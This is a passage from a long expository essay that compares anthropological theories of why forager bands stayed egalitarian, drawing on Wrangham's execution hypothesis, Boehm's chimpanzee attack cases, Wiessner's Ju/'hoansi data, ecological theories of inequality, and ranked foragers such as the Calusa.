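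One reply is that Gintis and colleagues try to explain how rule by the strongest male ended, while Wrangham tries to explain why faces shrank and people became less quick-tempered. Weapons could have weakened alpha males long before 300,000 years ago without changing the skull, since, as Gintis and colleagues admit, social structure leaves no direct trace in the ground. The two accounts are then compatible, but the weapons theory has no date that anyone could check.

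Another possible reply is that evolution responded slowly. Wrangham counts 300,000 years as about 12,000 generations, so the 100,000 years between the spears and Jebel Irhoud would be about 4,000 generations. Selection could have been acting for that long before its effects appeared in the fossils. But this does not explain why Neanderthals, who had similar spears, did not change in the same way, unless weapons had this effect only in combination with something else.

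Wrangham's timing argument would lose its main example if the Schöningen spears turned out to be much younger than 300,000 years, although he also infers from signs of hunting that people had dangerous weapons well before Schöningen. Stone technology did become more complex around 300,000 years ago, so a better spear from that period may still be found. Wrangham also grants that the fossil features he reads as signs of domestication might have evolved separately, for reasons unrelated to aggression, and that our ancestors may have become less aggressive much earlier, throughout the genus, which would fit Bingham's view well.

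On present evidence, the timing objection counts strongly against the claim that weapons alone made *Homo sapiens* less aggressive, but only weakly against the claim that weapons helped make equality possible. Wrangham himself describes the main proposals as potentially complementary.

### When the bully is armed too

Weapons also help the man who wants to dominate. He may be the best shot in camp, and he can ambush his critics as easily as they can ambush him. Hobbes saw that where everyone is easy to kill, everyone has a reason to strike first. The fights and revenge killings that Lee recorded among the !Kung show that being armed did not always keep men peaceful.

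A bully is vulnerable mainly because he has many enemies. A man who dominates twenty people gives all of them a reason to kill him. He has to guard against every one of them, while they have only him to fear and can choose when to attack. Being the strongest helps him little, because a weak man can kill him with an arrow. Better weapons would give him an advantage, but in these bands anyone could collect the materials and make a bow. Armour and shields, which might have protected him, came late.

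Those advantages do not make it safe to confront him. Gintis and colleagues note that an outnumbered victim can still inflict casualties, as /Twi did. Even when the group is likely to win, the first person to attack may face bad odds. A coalition can reduce this risk by attacking together, but a lone killer has to rely on surprise.

The advantage shifts to someone seeking dominance when he can pay for protection. According to Gintis and colleagues, this became possible once people could accumulate wealth, such as stored food or land. Someone who controlled that wealth could reward allies and hire guards, and domination was worthwhile as long as it brought in more than they cost. Guards undermine Woodburn's mechanism in particular, because they watch while their employer sleeps. A neighbour with a bow then needs a coalition of his own to get past several armed people.

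## The view that language made planned killing possible

A Hadza archer could ambush a bully without help, but he could not be sure the rest of the camp would approve. If they didn't, they might decide that he was now the dangerous one and kill him too. Partly for this reason, Wrangham thinks that talk mattered more than weapons. In his account, the decisive change came when several people could agree in private to kill a particular member of their group and plan how to do it. He calls a killing planned this way *targeted conspiratorial killing*.

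### What agreeing beforehand adds

The best fighter in a group can beat any challenger who faces him alone, and he keeps his position by reacting violently to the first sign of a challenge. Killers who plan their attack can avoid an open fight by choosing a moment when he cannot defend himself and striking before he knows that he needs allies. Wrangham argues that this lets them kill even the most intimidating man at little risk to themselves.

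Wrangham points out that a chimpanzee cannot tell another that it wants to kill a certain male, explain why, find out whether the other feels the same, or arrange to meet somewhere later to do it. Chimpanzees can raid a neighbouring community without such communication because every outsider is a target for every raider. Within their own community, any of the others might side with the target, and a male cannot ask them whether they would.

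In *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, Wrangham (2021) describes how the change could have happened. Half a million years ago, our ancestors lived in groups of perhaps 20 to 30, each under an alpha male, and their language was too crude to share detailed intentions. Between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, it became good enough for the subordinate males to conspire. They killed alphas, even close relatives, until behaving like an alpha was no longer an advantage. Wrangham bases the dates on changes in human fossils and genes, and he accepts that any such account is speculative because behaviour does not fossilise.

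Wrangham's argument also depends on the assumption that subordinates are always better off killing a selfish alpha if they can do it with little risk or effort, and before he can gather allies. He admits that nobody seems to have worked out formally when this is true. Subordinates might do better to keep an alpha who contributes a lot to what the group does together.

### Thirteen attacks among chimpanzees

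Boehm thought that chimpanzees could also get rid of their bullies, which would mean that language could not have made the difference. He compiled 13 cases of severe gang attacks by chimpanzees on adult males of their own community and concluded that the attackers singled out bullies. Wrangham reviewed the same 13 cases, corrected some details, and reached the opposite conclusion.

Seven of the victims died immediately or within days. The other six survived but lost rank, some after a long time alone. The worst bully in a chimpanzee community is always the alpha, who makes all the others signal submission, so if attackers were picking out bullies, alphas should have been the most common victims. Wrangham counts three attacks on an alpha and six in which the alpha was an attacker. In his list of individual cases, the alpha wins seven times rather than six, but on either count alphas were attackers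 more often than victims. Of the three alphas attacked, one died and two lost their position.

Pimu was the alpha of a chimpanzee community in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. He was grooming with a rival, Primus, when he bit Primus on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit him in the face, and they fought while two other males tried to separate them. Nine minutes after the fight began, Primus had left and Pimu was wounded. Four males then arrived and immediately attacked Pimu. They attacked him on and off for more than two hours, although two males defended him to some extent. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the new alpha. Wrangham thinks that Alofu heard the fight and came to take advantage of it. Of the 13 cases, this is the only one in which a gang killed a reigning alpha, and it started with a quarrel that his killers had not arranged.

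The other attacks look no more planned. Observers saw five attacks from the beginning, and in four of them the victim had joined his attackers. In three cases the animals had been together for some time before the violence started, once for at least eleven minutes. Chimpanzees who raid a neighbouring community, by contrast, go looking for a victim, stop to listen, stalk him silently, and attack as soon as they reach him.

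Attacks within the community were also riskier for the attackers. Two of the lethal attacks involved only two aggressors, and more than half of the gangs had five members or fewer. Among ten lethal attacks on males from other communities, only one involved fewer than six attackers. Attackers were injured in three of Boehm's cases, while victims from other communities can rarely fight back.

There are only thirteen cases, and observers reconstructed three of them from what they found afterwards. Two of those three victims, Foudouko and Ntologi, were former alphas. Other males may have killed them over old grudges, which would fit Boehm's reading better, but it is not certain that chimpanzees killed Ntologi. The cases are too few and uncertain to show that resentment plays no part, but they are better evidence that chimpanzees do not reliably remove a reigning alpha.

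### Why a killing can abolish the alpha

According to Wrangham, the male who led a chimpanzee gang was always the alpha afterwards, whether he had kept the position or just won it. The others tended to join whoever was winning. A gang attack therefore settles who the alpha is, and a new alpha bullies the rest as the old one did. So chimpanzees can kill members of their own community without making bullying a worse strategy for the males who are good at it.

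Human conspirators can kill a dominant man without a champion who could beat him in a fight, so nobody earns the top position by leading the attack. They can also kill, in the same way, any conspirator who tries to take his place. Wrangham adds that most subordinates should prefer to abolish the position, because every man in the alliance then gets a share of the power, whereas only one male takes over when a chimpanzee alpha falls.

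An alliance that can safely kill the most dangerous man in the group also has power over everyone else, because it can kill anybody, including people who are merely selfish or disobedient. Wrangham thinks that the moral rules which followed partly served the men who enforced them, for example by requiring young men to obey and women to accept male dominance. He doubts that women necessarily gained from the alpha's removal. Alphas direct most of their aggression at male rivals, and male gorillas are seldom very aggressive towards the females in their group, even though they dominate them completely.

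One weakness of the argument is that language helps ambitious men too. A few of them could conspire to kill their critics and then rule together. Wrangham recognises that violent men may now belong to a coalition. His theory explains why the best fighter could no longer rule by strength alone, but it explains why bands stayed equal only if the majority was better at conspiring than any faction within it. A faction would have trouble hiding its plans in a camp of a few dozen people, but so would the majority.

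### How people talk each other into acting

Studies of everyday criticism show how people find out who is on their side. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), the anthropologist Polly Wiessner analysed her notes on 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, whom Lee called the !Kung. She recorded about half in 1974 and the rest in 1996 and 1997, noting who criticised whom, who joined in, and what happened over the following days, weeks or months. Criticism came up in 171 conversations and praise in only 22.

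Complaining is a low-risk way to test opinion. Listeners put about 6% of the criticisms down to jealousy and eventually told the complainer to be quiet. Someone who gets this response learns, before he has done anything dangerous, that he would be acting alone. But in 128 of the 171 cases, three or more people took part in the criticism. Individuals usually dealt on their own with relatives who neglected them, but all 29 complaints about "big-shot" behaviour, or acting as if one were above other people, came from groups.

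Anyone could begin the criticism. In the 138 cases where one person clearly did, women began it 72 times and men 66 times, but men were the targets in 110. Men often left criticism of other men to women, because an argument between two men could turn violent. The coalitions Boehm and Wrangham describe consist mainly of men, but in this sample women played at least as large a part as men in criticising people who had gone too far.

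Wiessner also asked people which of their campmates were "strong", meaning influential and usually skilled at things like mediating, hunting or healing. The strong started criticism and were its targets about twice as often as average people. People considered weak criticised the strong to their faces. Most of the strong took it well, and some got drunk or made fools of themselves to show that they were still like everyone else.

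Talk also spreads reputations. About a third of the critical conversations included visitors, usually close relatives of people in the camp. Most criticism stayed in the camp, but news of violence, sexual misconduct and the levelling of big shots travelled further. So if a violent man moved to another camp, people there would probably already have heard about him.

People can act against a dangerous person more easily when they know others will join in. Opinion rallied against the offender in 44 cases, all of which involved group criticism. In about 10% of all cases the target was absent, and people used the conversation to build a coalition that would act later. In the two most important cases in 1974, groups had withdrawn to land that others also had a right to use. Relatives repeatedly recited their genealogies to establish their own claims and rally other co-owners. One group heard about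 this, returned briefly and invited others to join them. The other group stayed away, and some members of the coalition went to the land anyway.

In all her years with the Ju/'hoansi, Wiessner never saw anyone punished for staying out of a dispute. Everyone present joined in the criticism in only 43 of the 128 group cases. In the others, some people kept quiet because they disagreed, wanted to protect a relationship, or wanted the target to have enough friends left to stay in the camp. Of the 43 unanimous cases, 19 were harsh attempts to expel somebody or remove a leader. People may have wanted wider agreement before taking such serious steps, though those who disagreed may also have stayed away from the conversation.

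Wrangham reports that foragers who had agreed on a killing most often chose one man, typically a relative of the victim, to carry it out in an ambush. Choosing a relative avoids a feud, and a relative can probably also get close without arousing suspicion. In other cases a group attacked together, or one man acted alone and the community approved afterwards.

Agreeing on a killing beforehand does not always make it safe for the attackers. When /Twi's neighbours agreed to kill him, the man who ambushed him nearly lost the fight. The main benefit of the agreement in this case was that others joined in and finished the killing.

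### How rarely criticism leads to more

None of the criticism that Wiessner recorded led to a killing. In 39% of cases the target heard the message but did not visibly respond, and she estimated that only about a third of these people changed their behaviour. In another 13% the target took corrective action or considered it. Seven cases led people to leave the camp for a while, five led to violence without serious injuries, and two led to ostracism. The violence started between two people and grew into a brawl, until the fighters' strongest relatives held them back.

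Even a coalition that had months to organise could fail. In the 1990s some villagers tried to remove a leader who had become self-centred, and criticised him for secretly consuming too much tea and sugar. Whenever his reputation was about to reach a new low, he won back his influence by killing a large animal and sharing it out, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. He died before they could depose him.

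Wiessner recorded conversations only when more than three people were present, so she would have missed some of the talk that matters most to Wrangham, such as two men planning an ambush. The Ju/'hoansi could also take particularly difficult cases to outside courts, which gave them less reason to plan a killing. Her study shows how people can build a coalition through talk, but only in disputes that nobody expected to end in death.

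Singh and Garfield (2022) conclude from Wiessner's work that verbal sanctions were common among the Ju/'hoansi but apparently had limited effect. In their own study of the Mentawai of Indonesia, penalties did more to restore cooperation between offender and victim than to enforce community norms. This is a problem for Wrangham, whose argument requires people to punish on behalf of the group even when the offender has not harmed them.

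The cross-cultural study *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* also fits his theory awkwardly. Punishment through loss of reputation was associated with egalitarianism and the absence of food storage, while execution was moderately associated with social stratification. If executions kept people equal, we might expect more of them in equal societies. The pattern does not refute Wrangham, because rulers execute people for their own reasons and an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. But it does mean that we can infer little about whether a society's members are equal from evidence of execution there.

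Language also does not always keep violent people in check. Between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol became easier to get and life changed rapidly, killings among the Ju/'hoansi rose enormously and the killers faced few consequences. People could still discuss who was dangerous, but Wiessner thinks they stood to lose so much by punishing others that even those most willing to do it held back.

### Why language would have come first

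Wrangham objected to the weapons theory partly because Neanderthals apparently had lethal weapons too but did not change as our species did. The same objection could apply to his own theory, which predicts that our ancestors could talk well enough to conspire and that Neanderthals could not. Wrangham considers this plausible but notes that researchers hotly debate it. The linguists Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson, for example, have argued that Neanderthals had language much like ours. If they are right, language alone does not explain why our species changed and Neanderthals did not.

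It is also unclear that language came first. People who attack each other less can spend more time close together and talk more, so sophisticated language may have developed only after people became calmer. Several researchers have proposed this order of events. If it is correct, something other than planned killing must have started the change in temperament. Wrangham acknowledges the difficulty and says that apparently nobody has explained how language could have become sophisticated beforehand, or why it did so only in our lineage.

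He himself suggests that language improved for unrelated reasons until people could plan killings. In his account, killing off aggressive men then made groups more tolerant, tolerance improved communication, and better communication made killings easier to plan. A more gradual version might avoid the question of which came first, because even crude language could have supported crude plots. But it would make the change harder to date, and it would still not explain why Neanderthals did not change in the same way.

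Bonobos show that less aggressive males can evolve without language or planned killing. Wrangham thinks that coalitions of females caused this by making aggression less rewarding for males. He does not apply this explanation to humans, because he finds no consistent evidence that women in foraging societies use coalitions to control aggressive men. His evidence comes from recent foragers, and women may have acted differently 300,000 years ago, but his own theory also relies on evidence from recent foragers.

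### Whether ostracism could have been enough

People who can use language to agree on a killing can also use it to agree to shun somebody. Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, question how much Wrangham emphasises executions. They point out that Boehm also thought other ways of resisting would-be alphas were important in human evolution. On the account they draw from Boehm, people who tried to dominate others or refused to share had fewer children, partly because others ostracised them. Such people were probably also less likely to be copied, so their behaviour could have become less common through culture as well as through genes.

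Wrangham reads them as proposing that ostracism could have had the same effect without killing. He replies that nobody has shown that ostracism, or any similar lesser punishment, can reduce a bully's number of descendants unless it is backed by the threat of execution. A man who is stronger than everyone else can simply take food from people who don't want to share with him, just as a male lion feeds on what the females have killed. Killing him may also be safer than a milder punishment, because it prevents him from taking revenge.

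Wiessner's cases show that ostracism can work when the target depends on others. In the 1990s one village refused to share with a family whose behaviour people found threatening, and asked Wiessner to give the family nothing either. The family left. Some years earlier, one of the best hunters in the area had gone to live in the nearby hills after people accused him of incest. His close relatives kept visiting and staying with him, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again.

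Neither case tests Wrangham's point, because Wiessner does not describe the hunter or the family as trying to take anything by force. The hunter also went on living with his family, so his exile may not have reduced the number of his descendants. To show that ostracism was enough, we would need cases in which a band shunned a man willing to use force, and he gave in or left although nobody was prepared to kill him. A band could also have moved away from such a man at night, but it would then have had to stay ahead of him or fight him when he caught up.

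The evidence for execution is also incomplete. Wrangham notes that ethnographers have recorded capital punishment among mobile foragers on every inhabited continent, and that aggressive bullies were common victims. But he calls this record thin, because the practice tended to disappear very quickly. Nobody knows how often earlier bands killed such men, or how many they would have had to kill to change human temperament. Bands could also have used both ostracism and execution, shunning most offenders and killing only the few who would not stop. In that case the theories would differ mainly over how often shunning failed.

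## The view that equality depended on ecology and was neither universal nor ancient

In the accounts of Boehm, Bingham and Wrangham, a band had no chief because its members could defeat anyone who tried to become one. Anthropologists who study how foragers make a living often argue instead that in many places a man who wanted to rule had little power because he could not store up food and the people he ordered about could leave. On this view, equality should appear only where such conditions hold, and it need not have lasted through most of human history. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that it did not, and that foragers lived in many kinds of society, some of them large and ranked, throughout the Late Pleistocene (about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago).

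### Food that nobody could store or defend

Woodburn thought people were most equal where they were least tied to property. In what he called immediate-return societies, nobody has a surplus to lend or needs another person's permission to eat. In delayed-return societies, somebody can own the beehives or stored fish that others depend on, and can demand obedience in return for a share.

Smith, Smith and Codding (2023), in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, treat inequality as a matter of bargaining. How much a dominant can take from subordinates depends on their *outside options*, which are what they could get by leaving or resisting. If a family catches ten baskets of fish a week on a stretch of river that a chief controls, and could catch six elsewhere, the chief can demand almost four baskets a week before the family does better to leave. If the next stretch is just as good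 and nobody controls it, he can demand almost nothing, however strong he is, unless he can stop the family from leaving.

It must also be possible to control the food. A few men can guard a good fishing place, but not hundreds of square kilometres of thinly scattered roots and antelope.

*Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies* (Smith and Codding, 2021) compared 89 foraging societies along the Pacific coast of North America. The best predictors of lasting political and economic inequality related to how resources were distributed in space and time, even after the analysis controlled for shared history and similarities between neighbouring peoples. All 89 societies had language and hunting weapons, so these means of joint resistance cannot explain why some had ranks and others did not.

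Despite this result, enforcement may still have been necessary in the more equal societies. Rich fishing grounds could produce chiefs by making followers dependent, but they could also let a chief pay supporters to protect him, as Gintis and colleagues suggested. If he needed protection, his neighbours must have been a threat, and people in poorer places may have stayed equal because nobody there could afford guards.

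According to innovations-report's *Conditions for slavery*, the anthropologist Ian Keen compared North America with Australia and found no enduring inequality anywhere in Australia, which he attributed to inconsistent weather and patchy resources. But Singh and Glowacki record inequality in two Australian regions, the Murray River and southwest Victoria, where fairly settled peoples ate a lot of fish or eels. They count large differences in wealth as inequality even where nobody inherited a rank, so the two findings may be compatible.

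### Sharing because refusal costs too much

Foragers who do get a surplus may find it hard to keep. One theory, which Thomson and colleagues summarise, treats demand sharing as *tolerated theft*. A hunter who has killed a large animal has more meat than his family can eat before it rots. Another kilogram is worth little to him and a great deal to a hungry neighbour, so the neighbour will press harder for it than the hunter will resist. The hunter gives it up because keeping it isn't worth a quarrel. The neighbour acts only for himself, so nobody has to punish stinginess for the good of the band. As a by-product, no one accumulates enough to put others in his debt.

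This theory predicts that people will hold on to things that do not spoil. Lee found that the !Kung sometimes did, keeping dried meat for weeks or even months. But they and other San also passed durable goods along a network of gift partners, called *hxaro*, and strong social pressure kept people in it. People called anyone who refused to give "far-hearted" and might shun them. The Mbuti also withheld shares of food from people who had behaved badly. Declining value may explain why a hunter does not fight to keep surplus meat, but it does not explain why he is ashamed to keep a durable good such as a knife.

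People may also share as insurance, feeding others today so that others will feed them after a bad hunt. This depends on being able to find the same people later. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* notes that people are most likely to trade favours when they meet the same partners repeatedly. Among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, demand sharing is more common in camps whose members move more often. Sharing in these camps therefore seems to need only people who ask and people who find it hard to refuse, rather than a settled group that remembers who owes what.

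### Leaving a bully behind

A would-be chief's power depends on people doing what he wants, so he loses some of it whenever a family leaves. The family doesn't need courage to leave, and it doesn't need to coordinate with anyone else. Hadza camps traditionally moved every two to five weeks, and people changed camps freely. According to *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, an obituary from the Association of Social Anthropologists, Woodburn found that Hadza did not depend on particular relatives for access to food and decided for themselves where to live, which went against what anthropologists expected at the time.

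Leaving works only if there is somewhere worth going. Smith and colleagues argue that it is less likely to succeed as the population grows denser and the gap between good and poor land widens. But people can leave a man they cannot defeat, so exit could restrain even someone stronger than the whole band, as long as he needed followers and could not stop them from leaving. None of the enforcement theories can explain restraint in that case, because they rely on a coalition that could defeat him.

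Researchers could separate the effects of exit and enforcement by studying peoples who have one without the other. The Datoga, herders who share territory with the Hadza and sometimes marry them, move their homes often but mostly stay in the same family group. They have strong leaders, and the first-born sons of household heads inherit leadership positions. So moving often does not keep people equal if they must move with their leader. But the Datoga also differ from the Hadza in owning cattle, which fathers pass on to their sons, and the comparison cannot show which difference matters more.

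Foragers become less equal when they settle, as both the exit theory and the property theory predict. When the Lanoh of Malaysia, who had foraged and traded forest goods, moved into larger permanent communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership grew and elders began to assert more control over the young. Some !Xun who settled also developed central leaders and differences in wealth.

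The Tsimane of Bolivia fit this view less well. They farm as well as forage, seldom move, and have rights in land, yet they make decisions by consensus and have strong norms against stinginess and self-importance. This is close to the kind of case that could support Boehm, where leaving is difficult but people can still resist together. It suggests that enforcement can keep politics fairly equal in such conditions, though influence within Tsimane villages has become less equal as contact with markets has grown.

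Exit and punishment are also hard to tell apart when exit means avoiding one person rather than leaving the group. People in egalitarian societies choose every day whom to cooperate with, and *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* suggests that this may be why loss of reputation is a common penalty there. If each member of a camp separately avoids a bully because he is bad company, he ends up ostracised although nobody set out to punish him. We would know that people were enforcing a norm if avoiding him left them worse off, for example because he was the best hunter and they ate less meat without him.

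Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden build this mixture into their definition. They call a society egalitarian if its circumstances allow most individuals to secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. On this definition, levelling is one of several ways people secure that access, along with moving and demanding a share.

### Apes without property

Kristen Hawkes, an anthropologist who has also worked with the Hadza, points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that great apes accumulate no wealth either, yet all of them have male dominance hierarchies. Chimpanzees cannot store food, and a male still rises to the top by force. This leaves a serious gap in the ecological explanation, because the absence of wealth cannot be enough to explain the absence of an alpha.

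Smith and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inequality. *Achieved* differences depend on a person's own strength, skill or age and last only as long as those qualities do. *Institutionalised* inequality gives people power through inheritance or some other rule, regardless of their personal qualities. The lack of food that could be stored or defended explains well why bands had no hereditary chiefs, because there was nothing to inherit. It explains much less well why the strongest man did not take the best food and bully the rest.

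Freedom to leave might fill part of the gap in the ecological explanation. A male chimpanzee who tried to join a neighbouring community would risk being killed by its males, while a forager often had relatives in other camps who would take him in. If so, human equality depended on friendly ties between groups, which apes mostly lack. But a strong man could still follow his victims or take their food before they left. Ecology alone is enough only if few men would do this, and that would still need explaining.

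### Inequality inside equal bands

Even where these conditions held, equality covered only part of life. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden find that people in societies known as egalitarian are often unequal in bodily condition and skill, social connections, leadership, property or land, and number of children, and that there are often inequalities by gender and by age and knowledge.

The differences by age and sex matter most for theories about coalitions. Singh and Glowacki note that in some Australian Aboriginal societies a coalition of older men held ritual or political authority over everybody else. These men used coalitionary enforcement to keep others subordinate rather than to stop anyone from gaining power. Agta parents commonly arranged marriages, so a person who could choose where to camp might still have little say in whom to marry. Shamans also often used people's fear of their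 supernatural powers to gain political authority.

Woodburn claimed that immediate-return societies systematically eliminate distinctions of wealth, power and status, except those between the sexes. In the same passage, which P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* reproduces, he wrote that relations between men and women varied a good deal among these societies, although women in all of them had far more independence than was usual in delayed-return ones. The conditions that protected men may have protected women less. A grown man with relatives in several camps could easily leave a bully, but a child could not, and a mother with small children may have found it harder.

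Influence can also become very unequal without any force. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, studied *prestige*, the status that people freely give to those they consider skilled. In their model, 400 simulated individuals repeatedly either invent a belief or choose somebody to copy, and each choice raises the prestige of the person copied. *Prestige sensitivity* measures how strongly prestige affects the choice. If it is 1, somebody with about twice the prestige gets about twice the weight. If it is higher, a small lead attracts more than its share of followers and grows. When everyone in the model was equally close to one another, influence went sharply from fairly equal to very unequal once prestige sensitivity passed 1.25.

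The team then measured prestige sensitivity in 800 online participants, in 80 groups of ten, who judged whether a picture had more blue or more yellow dots. In 40 of the 50 rounds, each participant also chose a group member to copy, and earned more if that person was accurate. Participants could see how often the group had copied each member and how accurate each had recently been. Estimated prestige sensitivity was 2.76, which means that someone with about twice the prestige of another gets nearly seven times the weight. On a scale where 0 means that the group copied everyone equally often and values near 1 mean that it copied almost nobody but one person, the groups averaged 0.47.

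Morgan and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that prehistoric societies were egalitarian. But nobody in the experiment could give orders, and participants who followed the wrong person lost only part of a bonus. The result concerns whether people had equal influence, and few anthropologists have claimed that they did. It does suggest why the !Kung would have had to keep mocking their best hunters, since people tend to admire the same few individuals.

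### What contact did to the bands that anthropologists met

Singh and Glowacki trace the standard picture of ancestral life, which they call the *nomadic-egalitarian model*, to *Man the Hunter*, a 1966 symposium at which Woodburn, Lee and others presented their fieldwork. In this model, people lived in small mobile bands, stored little and kept one another equal for tens of thousands of years or longer. Singh and Glowacki say they have used the model themselves, but they give several reasons why recent foragers are poor evidence for it.

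Farmers may have pushed foragers out of the best land. Two studies tested this by comparing plant growth in forager and farmer territories, and found no difference. But both left out industrial societies, and therefore rich river valleys such as those of the Nile and the Mississippi, where foragers probably once lived well. Plant growth is also a misleading measure in rainforests, because much of it is wood, which people cannot eat.

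The foragers whom anthropologists met had also dealt with farmers and states for a long time. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60% of their calories by trading with farmers. The Hadza may have had iron for 500 years, and their numbers fell when the Masai expanded. The Penan of Borneo, whom outsiders long thought exceptionally primitive, seem to have become mobile to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders.

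The !Kung matter most here because so much of the evidence for levelling comes from them. Cattle-keeping Bantu peoples moved into their land in the 1920s. Tswana headmen gained control of the territory with state backing, and many !Kung families became clients of herders. Leadership among the !Kung seems to have declined as a result. The ethnographers Fourie (1928) and Marshall (1965) suggested that leaders had been men who inherited the position, and said that people regarded the leader as the true owner of the waterhole. Fourie thought the leader "does exercise considerable influence". Marshall, who described the 1950s, thought leaders had no power to coerce and mostly voiced what the group had already agreed. By the time Lee's informant said that each of them was headman over himself, other people had already taken over much of a headman's role.

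Some of the equality that Lee observed may therefore have been recent. But even Fourie reported influence rather than command, and evidence from before the 1920s is thin. Contact could also reduce equality. Outsiders who wanted somebody to deal with often treated a spokesman as a chief, as villagers did with the Mbuti, and this gave ambitious men a new chance to gain power. It is therefore unclear whether contact made recent bands look more or less equal than earlier ones.

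### Slaves on the Northwest Coast and a king in Florida

Another objection is that anthropologists chose which foragers to treat as ancestral. Boehm left settled foragers out of his database of 150 societies he considered suitable models for the Late Pleistocene, and others made similar choices. Jeanne Arnold and colleagues checked biological anthropology textbooks published between 2006 and 2014 and found that none mentioned settled foragers.

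The Northwest Coast had some of the most unequal societies without farming. Smith and Codding, in *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, contrast the fairly equal, plant-eating communities in much of California with the fish-eating societies of the Northwest Coast, such as the Tlingit and Haida, which were divided into hereditary elites, commoners and slaves. Salmon return to the same rivers every year, and people can dry the catch and keep it for the winter, so whoever controlled a good fishing place could control a large part of a year's food. Keen also lists dense population and the defence of territory among the conditions that produced marked inequality there. Slaves could not leave. Commoners who disliked their chief could, but probably for a poorer place or for one where another chief expected something in return.

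The Calusa of southwest Florida were even more hierarchical. Spaniards who encountered them in the mid-1500s described what researchers now regard as a state or a large chiefdom, ruled for life by a hereditary sovereign. Its core had 50 to 60 villages, and the ruler's domain stretched from Tampa to Cape Canaveral and the Florida Keys, an area larger than Switzerland. The Calusa collected tribute, supported full-time priests and soldiers, and carried out large building projects. They seem to have grown a little squash and papaya, but nearly all their food and wealth came from the water and wild plants.

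Both cases show that hierarchy can develop without farming, even at the scale of a small state. Boehm limited his claim to mobile bands, so neither case contradicts it directly. But both cast doubt on the assumption that nearly all earlier people were mobile, which he needs to extend the claim across human evolution.

Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions, on every inhabited continent, and show that they tended to live where food was dense, rich and predictable. Some of these peoples lived on cereals, gazelles or wild relatives of the llama rather than fish. Farmers now occupy many of the places where they lived, such as Japan and the Nile valley, which is one reason twentieth-century anthropologists met so few of them. Singh and Glowacki record reduced mobility in all 34 regions but inequality in only 17, so finding that a people had settled is weak evidence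 that it had chiefs. Only one of their eight African cases shows inequality, on the south coast of South Africa within the last 4,500 years.

They offer three explanations for why rich places encourage hierarchy. Crowded communities may need someone to settle disputes, groups with good land may need war leaders to defend it, and those who control the best places can demand service from the rest. In the first two, followers benefit from having a leader, so they may tolerate one they could remove.

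### Burials and Ice Age politics

Graves provide the most striking evidence for early inequality. At Sungir in Russia, Arene Candide in Italy, Dolní Věstonice in the Czech Republic and several other European sites, people buried some of their dead with mammoth ivory objects, pierced deer teeth and other goods. The materials were often rare or came from far away, and working them took time and skill. Many of those buried this way were children or adolescents, who had had little time to earn a high position. This suggests their families were rich or important and that children could inherit their family's standing.

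The graves could also have other explanations. A whole community may have worked on a child's burial because the death frightened or grieved them. People may also have honoured someone they admired but never obeyed, as the prestige research makes plausible. Conversely, a man who bullied his band for twenty years might have had a plain burial. Graves can show that some people received more labour and rarer goods than others, but not whether anyone gave orders or whether the living resisted. A plain grave is therefore equally poor evidence for Boehm's coalitions. Singh and Glowacki acknowledge that researchers still dispute the meaning of these sites.

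In *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* (2015), the archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber argue that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately alternated between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements. In the highly seasonal environments of the last Ice Age, the same people might gather in large numbers for part of the year, build monuments and hold grand funerals, and then scatter into small bands. If they are right, it would be a mistake to look for a single true form of Ice Age society.

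Some recent peoples changed their way of life with the seasons. In the Arctic, some groups lived in small mobile camps in summer and large settled villages in winter, and the Wik-Mungkan of northern Australia settled during the wet season and moved about in the dry one. Changes in authority are harder to find than changes in camp size, since a camp can grow without acquiring a chief. The best example in Singh and Glowacki's review comes from the Plains Indians of North America, whose military societies enforced order during war raids, buffalo hunts and large gatherings, so coercive authority can be limited to particular occasions. Nobody has comparable evidence for the Ice Age, because archaeologists cannot tell from a grave or a ruined building whether a leader's power changed with the seasons.

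If Wengrow and Graeber are right, Boehm was wrong about a long age of unbroken equality, but not necessarily about how people enforced equality. People who gave up hierarchy every year must have had some way of making leaders step down. Followers could have refused to obey once the occasion had passed, and resisted anyone who insisted, as Boehm describes. Or leaders may have lost their power simply because the families scattered, so that exit rather than resistance ended the hierarchy.

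### How much of the past the ranked foragers cover

Singh and Glowacki acknowledge that most of the sites with clear signs of settled or unequal foragers are less than about 35,000 years old and lie in Europe or around the Mediterranean. Only about a fifth of the Late Pleistocene came after that date. The last 35,000 years are also little more than a tenth of the roughly 300,000 years since the Jebel Irhoud fossils on which Wrangham relies. Singh and Glowacki also say they can claim little about earlier periods.

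Singh and Glowacki base their case for the rest of the Late Pleistocene on food. People on the coast of southern Africa were systematically collecting shellfish by about 160,000 years ago and leaving large heaps of shells by about 130,000 years ago. Later they also took seals and, probably, fish. Singh and Glowacki map 27 African sites, between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, where people used dense and reliable resources. Recent foragers in such places often settled and formed ranks, so earlier ones may have too. The inference is reasonable, but the sites show only that people had the kind of food that sometimes supports ranks. By Singh and Glowacki's own count, half of the settled peoples they list show no clear inequality, so evidence of such food doesn't establish that a group was unequal.

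Better evidence of ranked societies may be missing because fewer archaeologists have worked in Africa than in Europe, and because the sea has covered much of the coast where such people would have lived. It now stands about 120 metres higher than at the height of the last Ice Age. These gaps weaken the argument that ranked societies didn't exist because nobody has found them, but they are not evidence that such societies did exist.

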